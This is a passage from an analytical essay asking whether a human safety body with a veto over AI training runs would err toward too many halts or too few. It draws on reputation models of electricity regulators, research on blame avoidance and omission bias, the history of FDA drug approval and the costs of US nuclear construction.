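which is worse than the 50% from being generous. An able regulator can expect 56% from toughness and has no reason to avoid it. So if reputation matters enough (with these numbers, if δ is more than about 3.3 times W), less able regulators sometimes ignore their signals and favour the firm.

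Less able regulators can't always be generous, because then any tough decision would prove that the regulator was able, and they would all want to be tough. In equilibrium they are generous just often enough to keep the two choices equally attractive. Under Leaver's equations, with the numbers above, a less able regulator ignores at most about 13% of low-cost signals, however much reputation matters. If the two accuracies are 99% and 51%, the limit is about 43%.

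If everyone knows that weak officials halt training runs to protect themselves, halting a run starts to look like a sign of weakness, so officials gain less from it. The usual overcaution argument leaves out this limit.

The model also works in reverse. If outsiders learn only about wrongly generous decisions, less able regulators become too tough. If outsiders learn about both kinds of mistake, or neither, regulators can follow their signals.

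Halting a run is the tough decision for a safety body. A missed danger usually comes to light on its own, while a needless halt is hard to prove because the run never finishes. Under these conditions, Leaver's model predicts too many halts. If a lab could expose needless halts and conceal its near misses, the model would predict too few. We can't use the model to estimate the size of the bias, because it treats safe and dangerous runs as equally likely and both mistakes as equally bad, and neither is true of training runs.

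### What happened to US electricity prices

Leaver tested the model on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should care more about their reputation. Their commissions should therefore open fewer of the reviews that can lead to price cuts, especially when a company's costs are falling. The rival theory is regulatory capture, in which companies win regulators over with bribes or favours. It predicts fewer reviews when terms are long, because companies have more time to build corrupt relationships with commissioners.

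The data cover 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. With other factors held constant, commissioners with six-year terms were more likely to review a company in a given year than those with five-year terms. The difference was about 6 percentage points on average, 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen most, and zero for those whose costs had risen most. This pattern fits the minimal squawk theory and contradicts the capture theory.

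Household prices were also 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour lower for each extra year in office. Leaver values this at about $20 a year for the average household, but a household would save that much only if it used about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly three times what American households buy. A saving of $6 or $7 is more plausible.

The pattern may also arise because long-serving commissioners know their job better. Leaver replies that when states shortened terms, the share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points straight away, before the commissioners could have lost any experience. The records also don't consistently show whether a company or a commission began a review, so some reviews were probably requests for higher prices. But longer terms went with lower prices, so such requests are unlikely to explain the result.

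In the best data, fear of criticism made regulators too soft on the industry they regulated. The companies could see a commission's mistakes and had a strong reason to publicise the ones that hurt them. Households that overpaid by a few dollars a year mostly didn't know and had little reason to find out. Drug regulation, where the harm from approvals is easier to see, has a reputation for being too strict. Predicting which way a safety body would err therefore requires knowing who could see each kind of error and make it public.

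### Other ways to avoid blame

Voters tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that this is why politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. Officials who work for politicians also face more blame than credit. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports on research by Moynihan and Nielsen, who found that giving elected officials performance data on public services made them more willing to hold managers responsible, but only when the results were poor.

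This supports the overcaution argument's claim that blame and credit are unequal. But saying no is only one way to avoid blame. Weaver also lists keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the buck and joining the winning side. Politicians may give up their discretion even when using it could win them credit. Hood's *The Blame Game* describes how officials use public relations, organisational design and standard procedures to avoid blame.

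The governments behind a joint lab might therefore set up a safety body partly to have someone else to blame. The body might also rely on outside testers, or on a checklist that leaves nobody personally responsible. This could slow its decisions without making them stricter. It could also lead the body to approve a dangerous training run because it passed every test on the list, even if staff had good reasons to worry about something the list didn't cover.

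Fear of blame can affect how experts make decisions about risk, as it does with doctors. Catino, in *Why do Doctors practice defensive medicine*, found that about four fifths of Italian doctors admitted practising defensive medicine at least once in the previous month. Some had ordered unnecessary tests or specialist visits to protect themselves from lawsuits, and others had avoided high-risk patients or procedures. A safety body that delayed a training run for an unnecessary evaluation, to protect itself from blame, would be doing much the same as a doctor who orders an unnecessary scan. Because the figure includes doctors who did this only once in the month, it shows that the behaviour is widespread but not how much harm it does.

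Evidence from regulators is more mixed. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) studied six British systems for regulating risk and found that only three faced strong outside pressure to become more open. The systems' responses varied, and the overall pattern only partly matched that expected of organisations trying to prevent blame.

Overcaution can also attract blame. In the 1990s British ministers suffered for rashly claiming that beef was safe during the epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* (Hood, 2002) describes how a new government, anxious to avoid the same fate, banned beef on the bone. Public opinion turned sharply against the ban as soon as it began, and people who defied it became "martyrs". A veto on AI training may provoke less anger, because people had eaten beef on the bone for years and knew what they were losing, but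 nobody has used a model that was stopped halfway through training.

Officials may also overestimate how much blame will hurt them. In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected leaders who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it. This is only modestly reassuring for a safety official, who would still rather have had no crisis and whose job depends on a few governments rather than voters.

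### Omission bias depends on what counts as acting

People tend to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which psychologists call omission bias. Ritov and Baron studied it by asking people whether they would vaccinate a hypothetical child. In a scenario described on the Leiden Psychology Blog, flu kills 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5 in 10,000. Most parents refused the vaccine, even though refusing doubled the child's risk of death.

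People in Ritov and Baron's experiments were even more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but that no test could identify them. This should have made no difference, since the overall risk was the same. A safety body will often be in a similar position, knowing that a test would be useful but having no way to run it.

Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against whooping cough vaccination, to look for omission bias outside the laboratory. They found that it also played a part in parents' real decisions, although these readers were not typical parents. Connolly and Reb, however, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether parents' reluctance to vaccinate in such studies reflects a general preference for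 doing nothing.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 21 samples and found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, by an average of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If opinions follow a bell curve, a random person judging a harmful act would be harsher than a random person judging a harmful omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions, so it probably affects how outsiders judge a safety body more than what its members would choose if nobody were watching.

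Whether omission bias makes a safety body overcautious depends on what happens to a training run when the body does nothing. If every run needs the body's approval, the bias favours withholding it, because approving a dangerous run is an act and withholding approval is an omission. If the body can only interrupt runs, the bias favours letting them continue, because halting a run is the act.

Outsiders might not see it this way. After a disaster, few people would excuse a safety body because it had only failed to press a button, especially if pressing it was the body's only job. The bias is also modest, and these experiments don't support a discount on blame as large as the tenfold one in the first worked example.

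People also often overlook what they give up when they choose an option, a bias that points towards overcaution under either kind of veto. *Opportunity cost neglect*, a meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 14,005 participants, found an average effect of 0.22 standard deviations, considerably smaller than the original estimate. This somewhat supports the idea that forgone benefits draw too little blame, but the effect is about half the size of omission bias.

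### Who would complain in a joint lab

The answer has to come from reasoning about the people who would be involved.

The lab's managers would be the first to complain about a halt. They would know more about the run than anyone outside the lab, much as an electricity company knows its own costs. But while the company can open its books to prove that a price cut was a mistake, a lab manager can't prove that an unfinished run would have been harmless. If the run later resumes and does no harm, that is some evidence that the halt was unnecessary, though the safety body can reply that the pause made the run safe. If the body cancels the run for good, there will never be any such evidence. An official who mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment might therefore prefer cancelling a run to holding it for a month, even though a mistaken cancellation is more expensive.

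If the lab had investors, they could estimate how much money each week of delay cost them, and they would probably complain even if they had no opinion about the risk. Users would complain much less, because they would notice if a model they already used disappeared, but not if a better one failed to arrive. Patients who campaign for a new drug, by contrast, know which drug they are waiting for.

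The member states would probably disagree about whether to halt a training run. Governments with a large share in the lab would lose the most from a halt. Others might welcome one, particularly if they expected few of the benefits or feared that the largest member would control the finished model. After an accident, any of them might blame the safety body. *Blame Avoidance and Network Coordination*, a paper on crisis response, argues that organisations in a public network may care at least as much about their reputation outside the network as inside it, which gives them a reason to shift blame and makes cooperation harder. A government that had pushed for a run to continue could still tell its voters that the safety body should have stopped it.

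Governments could try to protect themselves from blame through their choice of experts. Hood points out that experts from a single school of thought are more likely to agree, which makes it easier for politicians to deflect blame onto them. But experts from other schools are then more likely to dispute the advice. A safety body whose members all held the same view on whether AI is worrying would have this problem from the start.

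Far fewer people would complain about a risk that the body let through, at least until something went wrong. Some of the lab's technical staff might object, and so might outside evaluators if the lab gave them access, but they couldn't prove that a run was dangerous if it finished without harm. After a serious accident, almost everyone would complain, including managers who had wanted the run to go ahead.

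Blame for approving a disastrous run could come late or not at all. Suppose an official serves for five years and approves 12 runs a year, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. Only about 6% of such officials would approve a run that ends in disaster. An official who halted runs would face angry managers and governments each time. The expected blame might still be higher for approving runs, but officials would face complaints about halts much more often than blame for a disaster.

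The first worked example assumed that a needless halt draws 0.1 units of blame. If pressure from managers and governments raised this to 10 units, with blame for an accident still at 1,000, the official's threshold would be about 1%, which is ten times too high instead of ten times too low. The overcaution argument depends on the ratio between blame for needless halts and blame for accidents, and nobody has measured either for a body like this.

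Officials' decisions also depend on whose approval they want. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that technology regulators tend to be overcautious, but also warns that those who hope to work in industry may avoid acting against a future employer. An engineer on a two-year posting from an AI company would have a reason to let training runs continue. An academic whose closest colleagues work on AI safety might find it easier to explain a needless halt to them than a missed danger.

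Leaver's results suggest giving such people longer terms, so that they spend less of their time in office thinking about the next job. Leaver does not recommend permanent appointments, because companies might turn to bribes and favours if criticism no longer worked, and the electricity data can't rule this out.

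## Evidence from drug approval in the United States

The overcaution argument is usually modeled on the FDA, which has had a veto over new drugs since 1938. Economists and doctors have therefore had time to measure the harm its caution does. Much of their evidence comes from the 1960s and 1970s, and the agency has changed a great deal since.

### How the FDA gained its veto

The federal drug law of 1906 let the government act only against medicines that were already on sale. In 1937 an untested medicine killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required firms to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The FDA could refuse an application, but if it did nothing, approval was automatic.

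Congress went further because of thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and reached more than 40 countries before anyone realised that it caused severe birth defects. In the United States, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. She had still not made a decision in 1961, when news of the birth defects ended the drug's sales worldwide. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide by then and might well have approved it eventually. Kelsey's delay protected Americans because it allowed time for evidence to arrive from countries that had already released the drug.

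The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required firms to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's clearance before testing it on people. Firms could also no longer sell a new drug without the FDA's explicit approval. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, calls the effectiveness requirement ironic because thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 act already covered. It reports that the average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty months in 1967.

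Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976, defended the system to a Senate subcommittee. In his testimony, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Congressional Oversight of Administrative Agencies* (1976), he compared the older FDA to a policeman on the beat who could only respond to violations. Later laws let it keep untested products off the market and moved the burden of proof to manufacturers.

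### Peltzman's count of new drugs

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the amendments in 1973. He counted the drugs that firms introduced before and after 1962, separating new chemical entities (drugs containing a single chemical that nobody had sold before) from other new products, such as new combinations of old drugs. These are his yearly averages:

| Type of product | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
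| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New chemical entities | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new products | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

Drug research might have slowed even without the amendments, so Peltzman also estimated how many new drugs firms would have introduced if Congress had not passed them. His statistical model predicted this number mainly from the size of the prescription market, and he checked that it matched the data from before 1962. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a critical account of the agency, the model predicted about 41 new chemical entities per year after 1962, but firms introduced 16, about 60% fewer. Peltzman attributed the difference to the amendments and concluded that they cost consumers substantially more than they saved.

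The main criticism of Peltzman's model is that it attributes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 to the amendments. The FDA and others argued that new drugs became scarce because researchers had run out of easy discoveries. Peltzman's defenders reply that the decline was much faster in the United States than elsewhere, which is hard to explain if easy discoveries were running out worldwide. However, the thalidomide disaster may have made American firms more careful than the law required.

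The sudden drop in new drugs after 1962 is good evidence that the amendments reduced the supply. But Congress wanted to keep ineffective drugs off the market, so some of the missing drugs were no loss. Whether the FDA was overcautious depends on how many of the missing drugs would have helped patients.

*Peltzman Revisited*, a more recent paper, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. This is a strong example of how valuable faster approval can be, but it concerns a product that turned out well.

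### The drug lag and beta-blockers

Other researchers compared the United States with Britain, where doctors had similar standards but the regulator was less demanding. For drugs that reached both countries, the United States was on average six months ahead between 1962 and 1965, but Britain was 15 months ahead from 1966 to 1971. Critics called this delay the drug lag, and it lasted into the 1980s. Of the 204 new drugs that Americans received from 1977 to 1987, 114 had already been available in Britain, for an average of more than five years.

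Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975), asked whether the United States had gained anything by waiting longer than Britain to approve drugs. They searched British records of side effects for harmful drugs that Americans had avoided, and found only a few, which had done little damage compared with older drugs. They also asked British specialists what their patients would lose without certain drugs that Americans couldn't get. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its greater caution.

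Doctors in Rochester, New York, were surveyed about twelve drugs, most of them in wide use abroad. The average doctor had heard of 1.6 of them. Only 6 of 45 doctors in the relevant specialties knew of salbutamol, which became one of the standard treatments for asthma. This is some of the best evidence that forgone benefits are invisible, because even the experts who would have prescribed the drugs mostly hadn't heard of them.

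The critics' favourite example is beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce the force of its contractions. The FDA approved propranolol three years late, and at first only for relatively minor uses. It didn't approve the drug for angina until 1973, and in 1975 it still hadn't approved it for high blood pressure. It kept several other beta-blockers off the market. Donald Kennedy, a later FDA commissioner, explained that some of these were suspected of causing tumours and that the agency had wanted long-term animal studies first. Wardell replied that one, practolol, could be saving 10,000 American lives a year by preventing deaths after heart attacks. The Patriot Post (2011), a conservative website, repeats an estimate that the whole delay killed 100,000 people.

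The larger number is hard to defend. It amounts to 10,000 deaths a year for ten years, but the trials showing that beta-blockers prevented deaths after heart attacks did not appear until the mid-1970s. For most of the ten years, doctors had no good reason to prescribe them for this purpose. American doctors could also prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses once it was on sale. Practolol turned out to be a poor example, because its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s after it damaged some patients' eyes and, more rarely, the lining of the abdomen.

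Even the figure of 10,000 lives a year is too high unless nearly everyone who could benefit would have received the drug. Long after beta-blockers had become cheap and familiar, UCSF (2000) reported on research showing that wider use after heart attacks could still save thousands of lives. If a third of suitable patients had taken practolol, it would have saved about 3,300 lives a year. That would still be many deaths to accept to avoid a suspected risk of tumours.

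Besides fear of blame, the delay may have had a cause specific to one part of the FDA. Schmidt, who was a cardiologist, recalled in a 1985 FDA interview that the agency's cardiovascular division had approved nothing "in year after year after year", and he didn't attribute this to caution. According to Wardell and Lasagna, Britain had lost its lead in antibacterial drugs by 1974 but still led in drugs for angina and high blood pressure. Fear of blame doesn't easily explain this difference, because officials could be blamed for a bad antibiotic as well as for a bad heart drug.

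Slow reviews explain only part of the difference in launch dates. Schmidt said that many companies started their trials in Europe, where trials were easier to run, and registered drugs there before applying to the FDA. But they went to Europe partly because American rules were tough, so the FDA is still responsible for some of this delay.

The comparison with Britain is weakest on rare disasters. If a less demanding regulator lets through a disaster like thalidomide once every 30 years on average, there is about a 71% chance that a ten-year comparison will include none. Wardell and Lasagna showed that the ordinary side effects of new drugs did little harm compared with the benefit of getting the drugs sooner, but they couldn't show much about the rare catastrophes that a veto is partly meant to prevent.

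### Schmidt's remark about Congress

Schmidt also gave the most quoted evidence about blame at the FDA. In all the agency's history, he said, "I am unable to find a single instance where a Congressional committee investigated" its failure to approve a new drug. He added that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. He concluded that FDA staff were under intense pressure to reject drugs.

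The Competitive Enterprise Institute takes the quotation from a 1983 book by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon. It appears to come from a speech Schmidt gave to the National Press Club in October 1974. Two months earlier, Senator Edward Kennedy had held a hearing at which several FDA reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they considered unsafe or unproven. Schmidt, who was new to the job, later called the hearing a "planned ambush". He knew firsthand what Congress investigated, but he also had a grievance about the hearing.

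The reviewers who complained believed that their managers were pushing them to approve drugs at the same time as Schmidt believed that Congress was pushing the agency to refuse them. Fear of blame may have affected senior officials, who had to testify, more than it affected the reviewers.

In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the FDA took 34 months on average to approve a new drug, when the law allowed six. Wardell reports this in the Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, and says that most of the eleven earlier public inquiries had also found delays. These inquiries dealt with averages, though. Nobody could identify the patients a particular delay had killed, whereas injured patients could testify at a hearing about a harmful drug.

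Schmidt remembered a saying at the FDA that if both sides criticised the agency equally, it was probably about where it should be. The blame formula b/(a + b) implies that an official who expects equal blame for both errors will reject a drug that is more than 50% likely to be bad. That threshold is right only if the two errors do equal harm. It is too strict for a drug that might cure a fatal disease and too lax for a mild painkiller.

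Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, also conclude that the FDA gives too much weight to harm from drugs it approves and too little to harm from keeping drugs off the market, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. Schmidt's remark supports the claim about blame, but it can't show how many decisions were changed by the wish to avoid it.

### How strict should a drug trial be?

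In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) tried to calculate the right balance for each disease between passing useless drugs (type I errors) and rejecting useful ones (type II errors). By convention, a trial must give a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. As a worst case, they assumed that useless drugs also have side effects.

The researchers measured the cost of each error in lost health, not money. For a wrongly rejected drug, they used the severity of the disease it would have treated:

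severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease)

The researchers weight each year lived with disability by the severity of the condition, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, partly because doctors have good treatments for prostate cancer. To score the harm from a wrongly approved drug, the researchers applied the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general, which gave 0.07. So rejecting a useful drug for pancreatic cancer does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it does slightly less.

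They assumed that a new drug has a 50% chance of working. They also counted harm during the trial, since patients may be taking a useless drug, and every extra patient delays a useful one for everybody else. They then found the trial size and pass mark that minimised the total expected harm. Some of the results were:

| Disease | Severity | Best type I error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
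| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the journal version, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the conclusion stayed the same.

Suppose firms test 100 useless and 100 useful drugs for pancreatic cancer. Conventional trials that detect 90% of useful drugs would pass two or three useless drugs and reject ten useful ones. The recommended trials would pass 28 useless drugs but reject only one useful drug. Excluding harm during the trials, the total harm from these errors falls from about 7.3 to 2.8 on the researchers' scale.

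The severity scores can also be used in the formula for the halting threshold, D/(D + L), where D is the severity of rejecting a useful drug and L is the severity of approving a useless one. For pancreatic cancer the threshold is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%, so the FDA should reject a drug only if, after the trial, it is more than 91% likely to be useless. For prostate cancer the threshold is about 42%.

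FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cites the study as support for the view that the FDA is far too conservative. Montazerhodjat and Lo themselves call such criticism "uninformed and vacuous" unless it takes account of how bad the disease is. The conventional limit was too strict for 20 of their 25 diseases and too lax for five, but they chose the diseases from the leading causes of death, so that split can't be taken as typical of medicine as a whole.

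The exact figures depend on some generous assumptions. Counting the whole severity of a disease as the harm from rejecting a useful drug assumes that the drug would remove the whole burden. If it removed only a quarter, the best error rate for pancreatic cancer would fall from 28% to about 14%, with the same number of patients in the trial. If four out of five new drugs were also useless, the best rate would be about 6%. That is still more than double the conventional rate, so there is still a case for leniency towards drugs for very deadly diseases, but it is much weaker.

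The FDA also applies the 2.5% limit flexibly. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, it can accept a higher risk that a drug doesn't work when patients are seriously ill and have few other options. This brings its decisions closer to the study's recommendations but makes them harder to predict and explain.

The FDA moved further from a single limit in January 2026, when it issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials. A Bayesian analysis combines a trial's results with a prior, which states what was already known about the drug. *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, by Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, reports that the agency would no longer insist on a type I error limit when the prior contains real information. Firms could propose other criteria for success, including ones that weigh risks against benefits. If the prior contains no real information, the usual limit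 would still apply.

This would allow the kind of calculation that Montazerhodjat and Lo made, but not require it. It would also give firms a new way to tilt the result, by choosing an optimistic prior. Gelman and colleagues therefore want firms to state the prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the conclusion.

### What happened when patients could see the delay

Unlike most patients, people with AIDS noticed the drugs they were missing. They knew which treatments were in development, had little time, and were well organised. Some smuggled in unapproved drugs, and in October 1988 a crowd of patients and supporters demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters. The agency made it easier to get experimental drugs before approval and let individuals import some unapproved ones. It had already approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in a record 107 days.

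In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if the firm runs another trial afterwards to confirm that patients benefit. By 2021 a third of the new drugs it approved came through this route, according to the Pink Sheet's *A Matter Of Precedent*. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved in this way between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of these uses.

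These approvals weren't necessarily mistakes just because the drugs' benefits were unconfirmed. For a deadly disease with no good treatment, Montazerhodjat and Lo would accept approving many useless drugs to avoid missing a useful one. An agency that cared only about avoiding blame for bad drugs would be unlikely to have created this approval route.

Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is a harder case to defend. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2021 because it removed plaques from the brain, although the agency's outside advisers had overwhelmingly judged the evidence of benefit too weak. Before the decision, the Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Most Controversial Drug Approval Decisions, From A To Z* predicted controversy either way. Two congressional committees investigated the approval, much as Schmidt would have predicted, but the threat of an investigation evidently hadn't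 been enough to make the FDA refuse the drug. The manufacturer gave it up in 2024.

Review times have changed too, particularly since 1992, when drug companies began paying fees to fund faster reviews. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) compared drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found that the median review took 322 days at the FDA, 366 in Europe and 393 in Canada. Most drugs that both the United States and Europe approved were available to Americans first. These results show that the drug lag of the 1970s was not a permanent result of giving an agency a veto. They leave out the years of trials that a firm must finish before it applies, so they can't establish that the FDA's overall demands are reasonable.

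Some of the FDA's own medical reviewers thought the change had gone too far and complained that standards had fallen, as Lurie and Wolfe reported in *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals*. Lurie and Wolfe worked for a consumer group that had long wanted stricter rules, but the complaints came from the people doing the reviews. The Cato Institute (2021), which usually argues for less regulation, published research suggesting one reason for such a shift. The public can count a regulator's approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear, and companies and patient groups usually lobby for approval.

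A well-informed company can also make a refusal very visible. In February 2026 a senior FDA official refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine because the company had not compared the vaccine with high-dose vaccines in older adults. The FDA reversed the decision about a week later.

### Applying the evidence to training runs

A joint lab's managers would be in much the same position as Moderna, while the public would be more like the American doctors who had never heard of salbutamol. The FDA's history suggests that a safety body's caution would depend heavily on which of these groups it heard from, and that this caution could change within a couple of decades even if the body's veto stayed the same.

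Drug regulation also shows that a veto can have large effects even when it isn't used. In the second half of the 1970s, drugs developed in the United States first entered human testing at half the rate of the previous decade, because firms were proposing fewer of them. A safety body might similarly discourage a lab from planning certain runs, and its record of halts would then understate both the harm it prevented and the benefits it blocked.

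A body that controls an early stage may also use its veto because it worries about a later one. According to Wardell, Schmidt described some drugs as held to ransom because of doubts about how doctors would use them after approval. Similarly, a safety body could block the training of a useful model because it distrusted how the governments behind a joint lab would use it, even if limits on the model's release would be enough to address that worry.

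The FDA's experience is least helpful for setting the halting threshold. A drug can usually be withdrawn, and for pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug is ten times as bad as wrongly approving one. In the trillion-dollar example, wrongly allowing a run is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly halting one. Statisticians can also work out how often a useless drug will pass a trial by chance, but nobody can yet work out how often a dangerous model will pass a safety test. A safety body could copy Montazerhodjat and Lo's method by writing down how much loss each error would cause for each kind of run, but it would have to find its own numbers.

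## Evidence from nuclear power regulation

A nuclear regulator can refuse to let a plant start and can order a running plant to shut down, the same two powers a safety body might have over AI training runs. Critics often blame nuclear regulation for making reactors too expensive to build and for the deaths from coal smoke that followed. But voters, governments, construction firms and rival energy companies also slowed nuclear power, and separating their effects from the regulator's takes some work.

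### How nuclear requirements pile up

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work in 1975, after its predecessor drew sharp criticism for both regulating and promoting nuclear power. Schaefer (2002) recounts the new agency's difficult start in *Regulating the NRC*. A major fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the NRC's reputation in its first year. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to a public outcry for more regulation.

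Rules for building nuclear plants expanded as worry about safety grew. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) describes how fairly informal practices in the 1960s gave way to NRC standards for placing concrete and testing steel reinforcing bars. After Three Mile Island, firms had to keep more records to prove they were building safely, and the NRC began to station its own inspectors at construction sites.

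Each of these rules may have been sensible on its own. But officials who fear blame have little reason to remove any, so rules tend to accumulate even if nobody wants so many.

Rules that change halfway through a project do extra damage. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, note that regulators often introduce new requirements while a plant is under construction, because they can't commit themselves in advance. Engineers then have to revise the design, and workers may have to redo what they have already built. (The NRC does have a rule that limits new demands on plants it has already licensed.)

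Radiation protection has a similar built-in tendency. Regulators set legal limits on the doses that workers and the public may receive, but they also expect operators to keep doses below those limits and "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This principle is based on the assumption that every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. If so, reducing even a tiny dose lowers the risk, and there is no level at which an operator has clearly done enough.

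The word "reasonably" allows for cost, but it limits spending only if someone puts a dollar value on each unit of dose avoided. Suppose a regulator sets that value at $2,000. A shield that avoids 100 units is then reasonable at $150,000 but not at $250,000. US regulators have sometimes used such a figure. Without one, "reasonable" can come to mean whatever the most careful plant already does, and the standard tightens each time a plant finds a way to reduce dose further. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption behind it.

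### Why American reactors became so expensive

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the overnight costs (construction costs excluding interest) of 107 US nuclear plants. Each time total US nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a plant more than doubled. Costs also rose within all four of the standard designs they checked, and in three of the four the first plant was the cheapest. Engineers had expected costs to fall as firms gained practice, and official guidelines assumed savings for repeated designs.

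Either accumulating rules or badly run building sites would produce this pattern. The researchers broke down the costs of one common design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase, although the reactor design had stayed the same. A 1988 account from a government cost database attributed the rise to the growth of safety rules, but also to inflexible quality checks, constant redesign, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that all of these caused.

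The most detailed part of the study covers the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that holds in radioactive material during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and checks that interfered with construction, and about 30% to research and development, including a new design. That leaves about 40% for other declines in how well crews worked.

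The first figure is the best available estimate of how much regulation added to costs, but it covers only the direct cost of a building that accounted for just 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant. The researchers also had to use their own judgment to divide falling productivity among several simultaneous causes. The new design was itself partly meant to improve safety. It can cool itself without an operator's help, which required thicker walls, and its steel shell is five times as thick as the old one. Safety concerns in a broad sense therefore probably caused more than 30% of the increase. The figure also doesn't measure waste, because some of the spending bought real protection.

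Poor management clearly mattered. In a survey at six plants, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. Missing tools and materials, a problem that has little to do with safety rules, accounted for 27% of that lost time, or about a fifth of the working day. But the rate at which nuclear workers installed steel and concrete fell five to six times as fast as productivity in US construction generally, with a steep drop between 1979 and 1980. The timing suggests that the response to the 1979 Three Mile Island accident made a large difference, whether through the rules themselves or the confusion they caused.

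Local politics also seems to have added to the cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. The NRC applied the same rules in every state, so local opposition is a more likely cause of the difference than NRC regulation.

### Costs in other countries

Construction costs in different countries suggest that safety regulation doesn't always make reactors unaffordable. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.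 In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus adds that about a third of all American reactors were under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, and that their delays and costs then rose dramatically. The institute campaigns for nuclear power, but the contrast between countries doesn't depend on its views.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of choosing their data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. Eash-Gates and colleagues also point out that independently checked costs are largely missing for Japan and South Korea, two of the seven countries.

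Koomey and colleagues also object that overnight costs leave out interest. This is especially important for judging a regulator, because a firm pays for delay largely through interest. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of US plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. A plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion would therefore have cost about $1.5 billion in total in the first case and $2.9 billion in the second. Any study of overnight costs, including the one by Eash-Gates and colleagues, leaves out much of the harm a slow regulator can do.

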